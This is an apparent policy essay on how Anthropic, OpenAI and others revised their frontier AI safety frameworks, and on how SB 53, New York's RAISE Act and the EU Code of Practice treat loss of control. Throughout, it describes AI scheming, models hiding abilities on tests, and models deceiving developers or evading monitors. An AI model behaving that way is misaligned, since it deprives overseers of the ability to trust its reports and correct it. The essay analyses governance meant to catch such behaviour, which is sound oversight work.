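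The ambiguity and the incentive both apply to scheming, where a model may hide its abilities and the evidence is harder to interpret. The argument that Anthropic could not meet its standards alone applies less well to scheming. Stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model may require government help, but a company can monitor its own models and limit their access without outside help. Anthropic could also have kept its promise to make an affirmative case about misaligned goals before training or deploying a model that could replace a junior researcher. Perhaps nobody can yet make such a case for a very capable model, but that is a scientific problem that would remain even if every competitor made the same promise.

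Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One goal is to log all critical AI development. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it.

Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment than any it has already analysed. This duty covers internal use before a release, which most safety documents published on release day do not cover. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that decision, and it can use the model in the meantime.

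### Broken promises and honest ones

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. Much of his evidence is what employees said about the old policy. When a critic complained that the old policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought such assurances made it socially acceptable to work there.

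Mowshowitz and Habryka agree that abandoning the old policy openly was better than breaking it quietly. Habryka calls the policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should have kept it whatever the consequences. But they argue that a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now offers only statements of intent, and that outsiders should trust its next commitments less. He also expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

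Hubinger replied that he meant the policy clearly defined the lines, not that they would never move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by now, and that the new commitments still matter because outsiders can verify more of them.

Williams and Freund make the best case for the change, which they present as their own view, not GovAI's. They think Anthropic had three choices if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last choice because they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep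 a commitment it will not follow.

Even so, they think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it calls the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifies deployment. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

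The argument from honesty explains why Anthropic dropped promises it expected to break, but not why it kept so few smaller ones. Williams and Freund suggest some it could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. For scheming, an obvious one would be a promise not to use a model in training its successors until the company has published its reasons for trusting that model.

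People who favour retroactive if-then commitments argue instead that a company should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, and that a score just short of a threshold is only slightly less worrying than one above it. On this view, a commitment should already apply while the evidence is ambiguous. The burden of proof in the old policy came close to this. But the evidence can stay ambiguous for years, and the pause could last as long.

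### OpenAI's rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and most of the document dated from 2023. The company said the new measures were part of a general tightening of standards and not just a reaction to the break-in. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and intended to involve outside organisations.

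The old framework stayed in use. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The post also set out the safeguards that such a model requires.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 edition, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to critical thresholds. The company therefore chose the "then" part of its if-then commitment after it knew which model it would apply to, how much that model was worth and how long a delay would last. The safeguards may well be good, but a company in that position has a strong incentive to choose ones it can finish soon.

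OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement framework by early December 2026. It had published guidelines on safety cases for training and a general account of its safeguards, but neither replaced the old thresholds. The categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards had still not become triggers.

OpenAI proposed an if-then commitment for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The company argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal. OpenAI did not say where the first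 threshold should be or what evidence developers would need to pass the check.

One measure OpenAI suggests for the thresholds is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Unlike most capability tests, it can be measured on ordinary text throughout training, when a model that predicted badly on purpose would be working against the training. But perplexity doesn't directly measure stealth. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the proposal's structure, which has a trigger and a required response, but fair about the missing threshold values.

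### What outside assessments found

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified what OpenAI's April 2025 framework demands, encourages, discourages or allows, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They found that the framework calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of the risks in the catalogue and leaves the chief executive free to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities.

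This method shows what a company could do without breaking its own rules, which is the right thing to ask about a commitment that has to hold under pressure. It doesn't predict what the company will do. OpenAI, for example, paused work on Astra under a framework that, on this reading, guaranteed nothing.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

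The percentages depend on the choice of criteria, and a framework with twice the score is not twice as safe. The same assessment found that a company adopting the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks would score 52 percent. Immature science therefore does not explain all of the shortfall, since a competitor had already written down something better. Both assessments predate the 2026 revisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

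### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards and manage the risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's or user's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

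SB 53 also contains something close to a trigger for scheming. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. One such incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This trigger depends on what a model has done, so a developer cannot avoid it by arguing that the model scored badly on a test of stealth. But it requires a report, not a pause, and the developer has to notice the deception first.

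New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version drops that ban and largely follows California's law, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Signatories must assess loss of control as one of four specified risks, and the Code lists deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources of that risk. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

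The Code is the only one of the three that requires a forecast. For each of their tiers, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. A company that has forecast a range of dates has less excuse for being unprepared after that range has passed.

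Signatories must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for almost the same thing. To meet this requirement, a signatory making an inability argument would have to include the conditions under which it expires.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
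|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Similar to California | One of four risks to assess |
| Company's own framework | Must publish and follow it | Must publish and follow it | Must implement it |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | Not required | Not required | Required, with reasons |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

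### Whether anyone can enforce a vague trigger

A company's legal duty to follow its framework may not apply to the document that contains its best-known promises. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's requirements, and says its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further than the law. Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance. If either company broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, California could not simply treat that as a failure to follow the framework the law requires.

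The legal document nonetheless prompted OpenAI to publish three tiers for loss of control, which its voluntary framework lacked. They appeared in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In the first tier, a model shows basic situational awareness and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. In the second, a model does work broadly equivalent to a human expert's and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. In the third, monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". This wording is very close to the Level 2 that Google DeepMind had dropped from its own framework a month before OpenAI published its tiers.

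These tiers are still not a firm commitment. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. It does not set a score for any tier or list the safeguards each would require. Deciding whether a model has reached a tier is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's legal staff oversee revisions. The company presents material revisions to board committees "for oversight" and publicly justifies them within 30 days.

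California's law requires a developer to describe its thresholds but sets no standard for how precise they must be. If a company promised to act when a model showed "significant" stealth and then did not, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the model's test results were significant under every reasonable reading of the word. A developer therefore faces less legal risk if it writes vaguely, which is a poor incentive in a law that relies on companies' own wording.

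Prosecutors would have more success against a company that skipped a promised procedure or lied. A company that promised an outside review and never commissioned one has plainly not complied. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. If internal messages showed that staff believed a model had reached a tier while the company publicly denied it, the vagueness of the tier would be a weaker defence. The ban may also cover statements about a voluntary policy, since the part about catastrophic risk is not limited to the legal framework.

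The law does less to restrict rewriting a commitment. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

The EU's rules deal better with a vague trigger, because a signatory whose tiers are not measurable has already fallen short of the Code. The European Commission, which has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since August 2026, can object to how a company defined a tier before any model reaches it. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers would be a natural test. The company could answer that these risks are new and that it supplements the tiers with evaluations whose pass marks it sets in advance. Its public summary gives no dates for reaching the next tier, though the full framework may.

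The size of the penalties matters too. A fine of $1 million is negligible next to the cost of delaying a frontier model. For a company with annual turnover of $10 billion, a fine of 3% would be $300 million, which is enough to influence a release decision.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Regulators and courts would mostly learn about a model's abilities from its developer. In October and November 2026, two companies began giving outsiders more direct access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

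On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The arrangements cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

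These arrangements mainly address a company's discretion over whether a model has reached a trigger. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report have shown that an outside opinion can be useful, even with limited access. With regular access, evaluators could watch over several months how a company uses its models.

They still cannot stop a training run or prevent a change to the text. They also work at the company's invitation, and a company that dislikes their conclusions could decline to renew the arrangement, though it would have to do so in public. Their access is most useful for triggers that depend on how a company uses its models, such as Anthropic's condition that its systems be "highly relied on", because the evidence is in the company's records.
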